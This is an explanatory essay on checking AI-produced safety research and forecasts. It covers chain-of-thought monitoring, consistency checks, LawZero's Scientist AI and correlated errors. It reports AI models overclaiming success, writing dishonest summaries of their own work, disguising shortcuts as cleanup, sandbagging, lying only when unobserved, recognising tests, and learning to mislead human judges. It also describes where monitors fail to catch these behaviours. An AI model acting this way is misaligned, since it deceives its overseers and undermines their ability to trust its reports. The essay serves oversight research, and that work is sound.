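The last row comes from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' real ones. An AI monitor looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity. Minor cases, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success, were common, but the monitor raised only 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the apparent improvement.

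Overclaiming also includes sounding too sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A checker can look for this by comparing how confident the paper sounds with any doubts the agent recorded while working.

### AI-written summaries

Few teams could read every trajectory, but they could have an AI summarise them. The summaries should come from a different model than the one that did the research, because some models have written dishonest summaries of their own work, as the table shows. Even then, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that AI evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

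The model that writes the summary can also misunderstand what it reads. OpenAI examined the mistakes GPT-5.6 Sol made when answering questions about Astra's runs and its own. It missed some of Astra's shortcuts because Astra had described them as ordinary code cleanup. In its own runs, it wrongly suspected honest work with a temporary hack that was later removed, and long reasoning confused it about whether a user had given approval before or after the code ran. A research summary could go wrong in the same ways, for example by presenting a change of metric as planned when it came after a bad result.

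People may also trust a summary too much because of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Bowkis and colleagues, citing a 2012 review of this bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, warn that reviewers who must check a lot of AI-generated work quickly will catch fewer mistakes. The software company that He and colleagues studied shows signs of that pressure, but their data don't measure how often people accept a wrong summary of a research trajectory.

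A team can measure how often its summaries leave out something important by having someone read a random set of trajectories in full and note the important points before opening the summaries. Reading a summary first could steer the reader towards whatever it mentions. If 60 comparisons reveal no serious omission, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of summaries have one. At 13 hours each, 60 comparisons would take about 800 hours. Fourteen would take about 190 hours, but finding no serious omission in them would only show that the rate is probably below 20%.

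A summary is safer when used as an index to the research log. If every statement in it links to the step it describes, a checker can quickly see whether the statement is true. Finding what the summary left out still requires reading the log.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. This can show why an agent changed its metric or dropped a run, which is often unclear from its actions. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly at safety research. A checker who saw only the model's actions would struggle to tell whether it was unable to do better or underperforming on purpose.

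OpenAI tests how much this reasoning reveals by having one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first did, such as whether a planted hint influenced the first model's answer. In different versions of the test, the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or all three. OpenAI then compares the monitor's response with the known correct one.

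In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of that opinion.

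Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor, although OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to monitor errors and flaws in the tests. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse.

OpenAI attributes the decline partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Transformer reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra solved maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI says that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. That is somewhat reassuring, because research involves many complex tasks, but a single choice, such as leaving out a bad run, may take very little reasoning.

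The trend may continue. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI expects that if future generations show a similar decline, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Developers can at least avoid making the problem worse. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models against what they write in their reasoning, because such training would pressure them to hide their intentions.

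Suppose one trajectory in ten contains a shortcut, and the written reasoning reveals 80% of these shortcuts. If a careful reader finds nothing in the reasoning, the chance that the trajectory contains a shortcut is about 2%, assuming no false alarms. If the reasoning reveals only 40%, that chance is about 6%. An admission in the reasoning is still strong evidence of a shortcut, but finding no admission is less reassuring than it used to be. Checkers therefore need to rely more on the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the outputs it received.

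The agent's actions and reasoning won't reveal a mistake that the agent didn't notice, such as believing that a test measures honesty when it doesn't.

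## Checking a probability when no outcome will ever arrive

The honesty team's predictor gave a 0.93 probability that the new model would report truthfully in a position where nobody can test it. The team can't score that forecast before deciding on the release, and no outcome will ever show how much the honesty tests reveal about that position. The team can still check the predictor's record on other questions, search its answers for contradictions, score the forecast against a substitute for the outcome, or rely on LawZero's argument that training would make such answers trustworthy.

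### The record on other questions

The easiest check is to look up the settled statements to which the predictor gave a probability of about 0.93. If about 93% of them turned out to be true, the team might accept the new 0.93. This takes minutes once the record exists, but it works only if the predictor's calibration carries over to a new kind of question.

Experiments on other AI systems suggest that good calibration on familiar questions often doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods for estimating how likely a neural network's predictions are to be right. Calibration got worse with every method as the test data became less like the training data, and a method's calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to its calibration on unfamiliar data. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict whether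 they could answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

Both groups could measure the loss of calibration only because their new questions had answers. Nobody can run the same experiment on questions that never resolve, so the team has to guess how much calibration the predictor loses on them.

The team can improve the guess with questions that resemble the real one. For example, researchers could train twenty models, ten of them to lie only when they see no sign that anyone could check. The predictor would then estimate how likely each model is to report truthfully when unobserved. The researchers can score these estimates because they created the flaw and know which models have it. A good score on this test would be more relevant than a good score on Tesla's deliveries. But a flaw trained in on purpose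 may be easier to recognise than one that arises by accident.

### Why 500 good scores can miss a shared error

Suppose the predictor overestimates how far good behaviour in tests carries over to situations without tests. Tests settle only questions about situations that have tests, so this error never lowers the predictor's score, but it can affect every forecast that remains unsettled.

A checker might start with three possibilities and update them by Bayes' rule after seeing 500 good scores. The starting percentages are made up.

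| Possibility | Before the scores | After 500 good scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on both kinds of question | 40% | 67% |
| Reliable on settled questions only | 20% | 33% |
| Unreliable on both | 40% | Almost 0% |

The 500 good scores all but rule out an unreliable predictor, which would almost never do so well. They don't help the checker choose between full reliability and the shared error, because both make those scores equally likely. The checker thought full reliability twice as likely as the shared error before seeing the scores, still does, and would after another 5,000 good scores.

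The checker can use these percentages to adjust the forecast. Suppose that when the predictor has the shared error, only half of the statements it gives 0.93 are true. The adjusted probability is then 0.67 × 0.93 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.79. Most of that reduction depends on the starting 20%, which the checker had to guess.

Asking more questions doesn't average out the error. If a safety assessment uses 50 of the predictor's answers to unsettled questions, there is a one in three chance that all 50 share that error.

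### Looking for contradictions

A coherence check tests whether a predictor's answers to related questions obey the laws of probability, which can be done without knowing any of the true answers.

For example, the team could ask separately how likely the model is to give at least one untruthful report in the untested position. If the predictor gives 0.15, that and its 0.93 for entirely truthful reporting add up to 1.08. The two statements are opposites, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and at least one of the answers must be wrong. The team could also ask how likely the model is to report its own mistakes truthfully. A model that reports everything truthfully also does this, so the probability should be at least 0.93, and an answer of 0.88 would be another contradiction.

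The team learns more if it asks about a specific worry, such as whether the model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose the predictor gives these answers:

- The model can recognise tests: 0.30.
- It would report truthfully in the untested position, if it can recognise tests: 0.60.
- It would report truthfully there, if it can't: 0.96.

Together, these imply a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.96 = 0.85, but the direct answer was 0.93. Either that answer is too high or at least one of the other three is wrong. The team can't tell which, but the mismatch is worth investigating.

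Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for AI systems whose answers people can't grade. They tested it on chess programs, which play far better than any human. Rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet the program Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Its strong overall record had hidden these errors. For the strongest version tested, a search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large errors than random sampling did.

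Fluri and colleagues also tested the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the share of cases with a strong contradiction, meaning one that scores above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A total that can only grow, or a record time that can only fall, does so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
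| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong contradictions. The newer model did much better than the older one on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Both models are now old, but this result is still a reason to include conditional questions in a check, such as "If A happens, how likely is B?"

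### How much coherence reveals about accuracy

Small contradictions are normal, so a checker needs a way to measure their size. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat the forecaster as a bookmaker who offers bets at its own stated probabilities. If it gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. The profit that the trader can guarantee measures the contradiction. For two opposite statements with probabilities p and q, it is

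−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which the 2024 study used as the limit for passing. The honesty predictor's 0.93 and 0.15 give 0.017, so they fail. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58 also add up to 1.08, but they give only 0.006, so they pass. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1 because small differences matter more there. In the honesty example, the two probabilities imply a 7% and a 15% chance of an untruthful report, and the second is more than twice the first.

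By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the checks, depending on the rule and the set of questions.

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate. They ran ten kinds of coherence check on forecasters built on eight language models, and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions that had been resolved. The table shows the correlation between the size of the contradictions and the Brier scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

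| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |

The check on conditional probabilities did best, while some of the simple checks were almost useless. Coherence tracked Brier scores overall partly because better models do better in general. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also tracked their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined coherence checks were only a slightly better guide than the exam. The study included few forecasters, and all the questions used for this comparison settled within a few months. Its results therefore give the honesty team a reason to prefer a coherent predictor over an incoherent one, but little reason to believe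 a particular answer.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In the same study, a program adjusted the answers of a small model, GPT-4o mini, to make them more consistent with each other. The model became more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but its coherence on other rules and the accuracy of its forecasts didn't reliably improve. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider a question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

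A coherent forecaster can be completely uninformative. One that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including those on opposites and rewording. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

A coherent forecaster can also be informative and wrong. Suppose the predictor gives only a 5% chance that the model can recognise tests. It puts the probability of truthful reporting at 55% if the model can recognise them and 95% if it can't. These numbers are consistent with a direct answer of 93%. If the chance that the model can recognise tests is really 60%, the answer should be 71%, but no coherence check would reveal the error.

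Passing a consistency check may mean even less for a Scientist AI, because it is trained to remove inconsistencies between its answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well without forecasting better. They suggest having another AI look for questions on which the forecaster contradicts itself.

Coherence checks take little human work, since software can write most of the related questions. The 2024 study produced 3,000 checks on questions that settle in 2028, and these checks can be run now. People still need to confirm that the questions are related in the way the check assumes. For example, "the model would report truthfully" and "the model would lie" are not opposites, because the model might make an honest mistake or say nothing.

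### Evidence that will arrive

A team that can't observe the outcome may be able to observe something that depends on it. In the honesty example, the team could disguise a test as ordinary work and see whether the model gives a false report. Before running the test, the team estimates the chance of seeing no false report, both if the model would be truthful in the untested position and if it wouldn't. Suppose the estimates are 95% and 40%.

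By Bayes' rule, a clean result on the disguised test raises the probability of truthfulness from 0.93 to 0.97, and a false report lowers it to 0.53. The predictor's answers also imply a 91% chance of a clean result, and the team can score that forecast against the test's outcome.

This check depends on the 95% and the 40%, and the disguised test can't confirm either number. If the model sees through the disguise, an untruthful model might also produce a clean result 95% of the time. A clean result would then leave the probability at 0.93. Building the test and judging whether the model could see through the disguise both take human time.

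### Asking a panel later

The team can also turn the question into one that will eventually have an answer, such as "Will most of a panel of ten specialists conclude in 2028 that the honesty tests were good evidence about the untested position?" If each specialist needs a day to study the evidence, one question takes about 80 hours. The answer will come too late for the release, but the team could collect these verdicts as a record for later decisions.

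When a panel's verdict decides the score, a forecaster does best by predicting what the panel will say, which is the same as predicting the truth only if the panel gets it right. In 1880, a panel of physicists would probably have agreed that the luminiferous aether exists. A forecaster who put 95% on its existence would have had a Brier score of 0.0025 (lower is better), while one who doubted it and said 30% would have scored 0.49. The doubter could have scored better by forecasting the panel's opinion instead of reporting their own.

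A later panel helps most if it will know things people don't know now. It helps least on hard-to-supervise tasks, because the panel's judgement is likely to be flawed too. Training a predictor on the verdicts is also risky, because it would learn to predict what specialists will think.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Economists have designed ways to reward forecasters when the outcome will never be known. All of these methods use other people's answers in place of the truth.

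The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each participant for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the participants predicted. Suppose 100 specialists say whether the honesty tests are good evidence about the untested position. Sixty say yes and 40 say no, but on average they predicted 75 and 25. The bonus is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

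- yes: ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22;
- no: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47.

The minority does better. The method relies on the idea that people who know something unusual also know that most others don't, so they expect to be outnumbered, while people who don't know it underestimate how many do. The method can therefore favour a correct minority over a mistaken majority. But the 40 specialists would get the same bonus if they belonged to a mistaken school of thought that was bigger than others realised. If all 100 made the same mistake, the method couldn't find the right answer because nobody would have given it.

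In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues described in 2021, two groups forecast without contact, and the organisers score each person by how close they come to the other group's median. On questions with known answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the truth. But the method doesn't reward a forecaster for knowing better than everyone else. Someone who believes the probability is 60% but expects the other group to say 90% gets the best score by answering 90%.

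In a self-resolving market, a design published by Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen in 2023, participants forecast one after another and can see the earlier forecasts. The market stops at a random point, and a late forecast serves as the answer for scoring earlier ones. It is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the late forecaster has seen more than the earlier ones. Someone who knows the crowd is wrong can profit by saying so only if later participants take the correction seriously.

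| Method | What earns the best score | If most people share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Later panel | Predicting the panel's verdict | Predicting the error pays |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer more common than people expect | An informed minority can win, but so can a misguided one |
| Reciprocal scoring | Predicting the other group's median | Repeating the error pays |
| Self-resolving market | Predicting a later forecast | Correcting the error pays only if others accept the correction |

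The team could compare its predictor's 0.93 with other forecasters' answers in any of these ways. The comparison is useful only if the forecasters have different information, and ten copies of one predictor wouldn't.

### LawZero's answer

LawZero hopes to train the predictor so that its answers to such questions can be trusted. To do this, it has to overcome the problem of finding out what an AI has learned but may not reveal in its answers. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

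In the honesty example, one predictor might estimate how likely the model is to be truthful, while another might predict what a well-informed person would conclude from the available reports. Their answers match on questions that well-informed people get right, so scores on those questions can't distinguish them, but their answers may differ in the untested position.

LawZero's argument has five steps.

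1. **Name the hidden facts in words.** In most statistical models, a variable gets its meaning from observed examples. In the Scientist AI, each variable gets its meaning from a sentence. People can therefore ask about something that nobody has observed, such as a model's intentions, by writing the sentence.

2. **Make the predictor commit itself on those facts.** Whenever a training record states that someone claimed X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations and give it a probability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio used the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The predictor should conclude that these people share a false belief, because that explanation fits the other evidence better than a flat Earth does.

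3. **Rely on language to carry the meaning over.** The predictor sees the same words in claims, paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. Bengio and colleagues argue that giving the words one consistent meaning is the simplest way to explain all these records, so the meaning should also hold for statements the predictor has never seen.

4. **Turn an uncertain statement into a definite one.** "The model would report truthfully" may never settle. But "given the data, the probability that the model would report truthfully is between 0.90 and 0.96" is either true or false. The starting beliefs and the data determine the posterior, so with enough computing power someone could work it out.

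5. **Allow for the predictor's error.** Suppose the predictor's answer is at most 0.02 away from the posterior. An answer of 0.93 then means that the posterior is between 0.91 and 0.95, so the statement in step 4 is true. If the error could be 0.05, the posterior could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.98, and the predictor's answer wouldn't establish that statement.

The argument depends most on the size of the error in step 5. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the predictor gets close to the posterior on almost all of the questions people actually ask it. Their claim that unjustified confidence will become very rare follows from this assumption in a short proof, because an answer that is much too confident is by definition far from the posterior, which the assumption already makes rare.

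The assumption already contains most of what the honesty team wants to check. It includes the claim that accuracy carries over from settled questions to unsettled ones, which a record of scores can't establish. It also allows exceptions. If the predictor is within 0.02 of the posterior on 99.9% of questions, a team that asks 10,000 questions should still expect about ten larger errors, and one of them could be in the answer the release depends on.

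Nobody can measure the predictor's error directly, because calculating the exact posterior is impractical for questions of this size. The researchers leave estimating the error to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would estimate how far to trust each answer and could decline questions on which it is unreliable. That would help if the estimate is good, but the team would have to check the estimate too. A developer could at least compare the predictor with the exact posterior on artificial problems small enough for a computer to calculate it.

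### A correct posterior can still be wrong about the world

Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could mislead the team. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior itself may be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting beliefs are poor.

Suppose all the data on honesty come from earlier models that couldn't recognise tests and behaved the same way in tests and in use. These data might support a posterior of 0.93 that the new model is honest. If the new model can recognise tests, that figure may be far too high. The team would then be wrong to rely on it, even though the predictor reported the evidence honestly.

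More computing power wouldn't help in this case, because it only brings the predictor closer to the posterior. The team needs new data, such as experiments on models that do recognise tests.

### What the predictor may leave out

LawZero doesn't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio's (2025) talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes a system that classifies each statement as true, false or unknown. He accepts that the system might have latent knowledge that a statement is true and still answer "unknown". He claims that, given enough data and computing power, people can trust a confident "true" or "false".

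He thinks this is enough for safety, because people can refuse any action the system isn't sure is safe. That works well for a guardrail, which only needs to block actions. But a research team that gets "unknown" still has to answer the question itself.

Bengio and colleagues say the problem is "not fully resolved" because the predictor may also hold information that no sentence expresses. They expect training to penalise most explanations that don't support the answer, because the probabilities of the intermediate statements feed into the final number. But they can't exclude hidden representations that never appear in those statements. A predictor that deliberately misleads on a few questions would be one form of this problem, and LawZero addresses that case in a separate argument about dangerous predictors.

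A hidden variable could also drift away from the meaning of its sentence. Asked after the talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule this out. For example, the variable for "the model reports truthfully" might come to mean "auditors accept the model's reports". The two meanings fit almost all the records equally well, because auditors usually accept true reports. They differ when a model can deceive its auditors, which is the case the honesty team cares about.

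### The tests LawZero proposes

Bengio and colleagues say that any working version of the system should undergo tests of how it interprets statements. For the honesty question, the tests might look like this:

| Test | What the team does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and translation | Ask the same question in other words and other languages | The answers differ |
| Contradiction and consequence | Ask about the opposite, and about something that follows | The answers break the laws of probability |
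| Claim against report of a claim | Compare "the model is honest" with "the developer's report states that the model is honest" | The predictor treats the two as the same question |
| Unfamiliar subjects | Ask for facts on subjects where the training data contain mostly people's claims | The predictor repeats the common opinion |

The tests in the first two rows are coherence checks, so they have the limits already described. A predictor that treats "truthfully" as meaning "acceptably to auditors" could pass both if it did so in every wording.

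Comparing a claim with a report of it comes closer to the problem of latent knowledge. A proper test needs claims that many people believed and later evidence refuted, along with claims that proved correct. The team would leave the later evidence out of the training data and ask the predictor how likely each claim is. A predictor that repeats opinion would give similar probabilities to both groups. One that weighs the evidence should give lower probabilities to at least some of the refuted claims, although for others the early evidence may have been misleading.

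Someone has to find those claims and remove every trace of the refutation, which could be slow. The test also uses only claims that were eventually settled, so the team again has to assume that the result carries over to claims that will never be settled.

Bengio suggested detecting drift by comparing how the predictor and an ordinary language model interpret the same statement. The team could describe a model that successfully deceives its auditors and ask both systems whether that model "reports truthfully". If the predictor's answer is yes and the ordinary model's is no, the meaning of the phrase has probably changed inside the predictor.

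## Checking the conceptual claims in finished research

If the honesty team gives its question to research agents, it gets an argument instead of just the number 0.93. Reviewers can follow the argument and rerun its experiments. But at least one step will rest on reasoning alone, and the conclusion can't be more reliable than that step.

### Finding the step that rests on argument

Suppose the agents' forty-page report argues that the honesty tests do predict honesty elsewhere. This is its argument in outline, with invented results:

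| Step | How the team can check it |
|---|---|
| 1. The new model gives false answers to 4% of the 400 test questions | Rerun the test |
| 2. Across 12 earlier models, test scores correlated at 0.8 with honesty in disguised office work | Rerun the analysis, then repeat it with other models |
| 3. The disguised work measured honesty rather than competence | Read the tasks, and run some controls |
| 4. The new model is no better than the earlier ones at recognising tests | Test it, as far as such tests work |
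| 5. The pattern will hold for the new model where nobody could find out about a lie | Argument alone |

The team can settle a lot of this in a few days. It might find, for example, that the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 12 models are too few to distinguish a true value of 0.4 from one of 0.9.

Step 5 differs from the earlier experiments, in which the researchers could always tell whether the model had lied. A model that lies only when nobody can find out might have been honest in all of those experiments. Researchers can try to convince a model that nobody will find out, but then they have to argue that it believed them.

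To find such steps, a reviewer can write out the argument as a numbered list and add any premises the agents left unstated. For each claim, the reviewer checks whether the team could observe anything before the decision that would look different if the claim were false. If not, the claim is conceptual. This is worth doing before rerunning any code, because the agents may have covered step 5 in half a sentence, such as "these results indicate that honesty generalises", and a team could spend 50 hours on the other four steps without noticing it.

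The reviewer can then look for a rival explanation of the same results. One is that these models are honest whenever they might get caught. This fits steps 1 to 4 as well as the agents' explanation does, so the experiments give no reason to prefer either, and someone has to judge how plausible the rival is.

### Carlsmith's account

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number has improved, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they also ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but they keep correcting their answers with new experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research lacks that correction. His examples from alignment include descriptions of how an AI might become dangerous, theories of what an agent is, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that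 a system is safe.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual here. Research can also stop being conceptual. People could once only argue about whether an AI might deceive its trainers, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models.

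Carlsmith is only partly pessimistic about judging such work. Philosophers agree more about what counts as good philosophy than about the answers. He is also only asking for AI research as good as the best human experts' work, which is a lower standard than conclusions verified to be true, and he finds current AIs decent at philosophy. But alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their own field is good, so it isn't clear whose standard the AI would have to meet.

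When the output is hard to judge, the process that produced it matters more. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one like it. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers of human research routinely rely on this kind of reasoning. They can usually assume that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this of an AI agent.

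If people can grade problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can study how an AI's abilities carry over to harder tasks by training it on level 1 and testing it on level 2. Success there is some evidence about level 3. In a related experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than its teacher, and the best methods brought it close to GPT-3.5. It gained much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task in the study closest to judging research.

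Carlsmith also hopes to learn about the process by looking inside the AI or reading its reasoning. All these methods can fail if the AI is scheming, because it could deliberately behave well on the levels that people can grade.

His plan is to automate the testable research first. Agents would run many experiments on the checking methods to find out which ones help people judge work they couldn't otherwise judge. People would then use those methods on conceptual research. He doesn't think this is circular, since building an AI that can do physics doesn't require doing much physics first. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an AI as good as top alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

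He accepts that the safety case for that AI would itself be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The honesty team faces the same problem. Agents could run thousands of experiments on how honesty carries over between settings, using models whose honesty the researchers already know. Step 5 would then require a smaller leap from the evidence, but it would still require one.

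### Objections and replies

One commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the measurements would only confirm both figures. According to the commenter, the shorter one is actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between nerve cells. The commenter added that some alignment experiments probably have the same fault, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

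Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but people can probably test it once an AI has suggested it. By his definition, it isn't conceptual research.

The commenter answered that when an AI reviewer reports that a paper has overlooked something, a person can usually check whether it is right, but they can't check a report that the paper looks fine, so they learn little from it. Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back, getting good criticisms from it is much like getting good suggestions in any field, such as for a better neural network design. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve that problem.

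The comparison seems weaker for safety assessments. A company misses an improvement if an AI fails to suggest a better network design, but a team may release a dangerous model if the AI fails to suggest that the models were honest only because they might get caught.

Another commenter thought the three categories were a distraction, and that research ranges from easy to hard to verify. They argued that in the sciences, people with good judgement can keep collecting more direct evidence until everyone else concedes, whereas bad philosophical ideas can survive indefinitely. Carlsmith was happy with that description but still wanted to include the reasons some work is harder to verify, and he regards the availability of experiments and formal methods as two of the most important factors.

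A third objection was that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in things like revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. Alignment research may therefore be harder to automate, however much effort goes into it. Carlsmith largely agreed and sees this as a reason to hold back capabilities research as well.

Another commenter asked whether research that still needs people is really automated. If it isn't, the plan may not deliver the promised speed. Carlsmith replied that people could review the research while it continued and interrupt it only when they found a problem. This relies on the reviewers noticing the problems.

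### Are errors in AI research harder to notice?

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues gave five reasons why reviewed research by AIs could contain more errors than equivalent human work. They didn't measure the difference, so each reason needs weighing against evidence from elsewhere. Human research has errors too, and in physics, later experiments have usually exposed them. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and it may not happen in time when a company is about to release an AI.

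The best-supported reason is that training rewards AI for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's drafts contain ten errors, five that reviewers always catch and five that they never do. Training on the reviewers' approval gradually removes the five they catch. The work has improved, but a clean review is no evidence that the other five are gone. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, though probably under less pressure.

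In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then had people judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming tasks. The judges had only minutes for each answer, so a safety team with days might do better.

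There is less evidence that AI makes mistakes too strange for people to recognise. Human graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found familiar failures, such as drawing a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts, but the study could only report mistakes that somebody recognised. Bowkis and colleagues also mention that models can sometimes tell from small clues in a text who wrote it, so a model might recognise that an agent wrote the test it is taking. A human reviewer wouldn't notice this problem by reading the test, but could ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested and who it thinks wrote the questions.

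Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to repeat the same errors, because agents share weights, training data and training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models, supports this. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so using a second company's agent as a reviewer may help less than expected. People share errors too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether.

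Volume is the reason a team can do the most about, because the team can choose to commission ten papers instead of a thousand. A larger body of evidence overloads reviewers and can also hide more connections between papers.

The most speculative reason is that future alignment research may depend on arguments that no human can follow. A team could refuse to rely on such arguments. If no other solution existed, the team would know it had none, which is much safer than wrongly believing it had one.

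Bowkis and colleagues add that errors can spread once agents design their own measures of success. If an agent designs an honesty score that counts refusals as honest answers, and fifty later papers optimise that score, all fifty will have the same flaw.

Checkers can check agents in ways they can't check human researchers. They can read the full log, rerun the same agent on a question with a known answer, or give a fresh copy of the agent the data without the conclusion and see whether it reaches the same one. These options may not make up for the other problems, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

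### Ten papers and one shared assumption

A safety assessment also has to combine many pieces of research, and this can go wrong even if every piece is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a set of papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next system is unsafe. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45. A safe system is twice as likely to pass, so each pass halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The odds start at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If the papers are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a risk of about 0.04%.

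Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, for example that the model can't recognise tests. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, and if it is, an unsafe system passes each test as often as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe system passes all ten is then

0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0352.

A safe system passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, whether or not the assumption holds. Ten passes are therefore only about ten times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. The same ten results now imply a risk of about 4%, roughly 100 times the first estimate.

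| Papers, all passed | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 4.1% |

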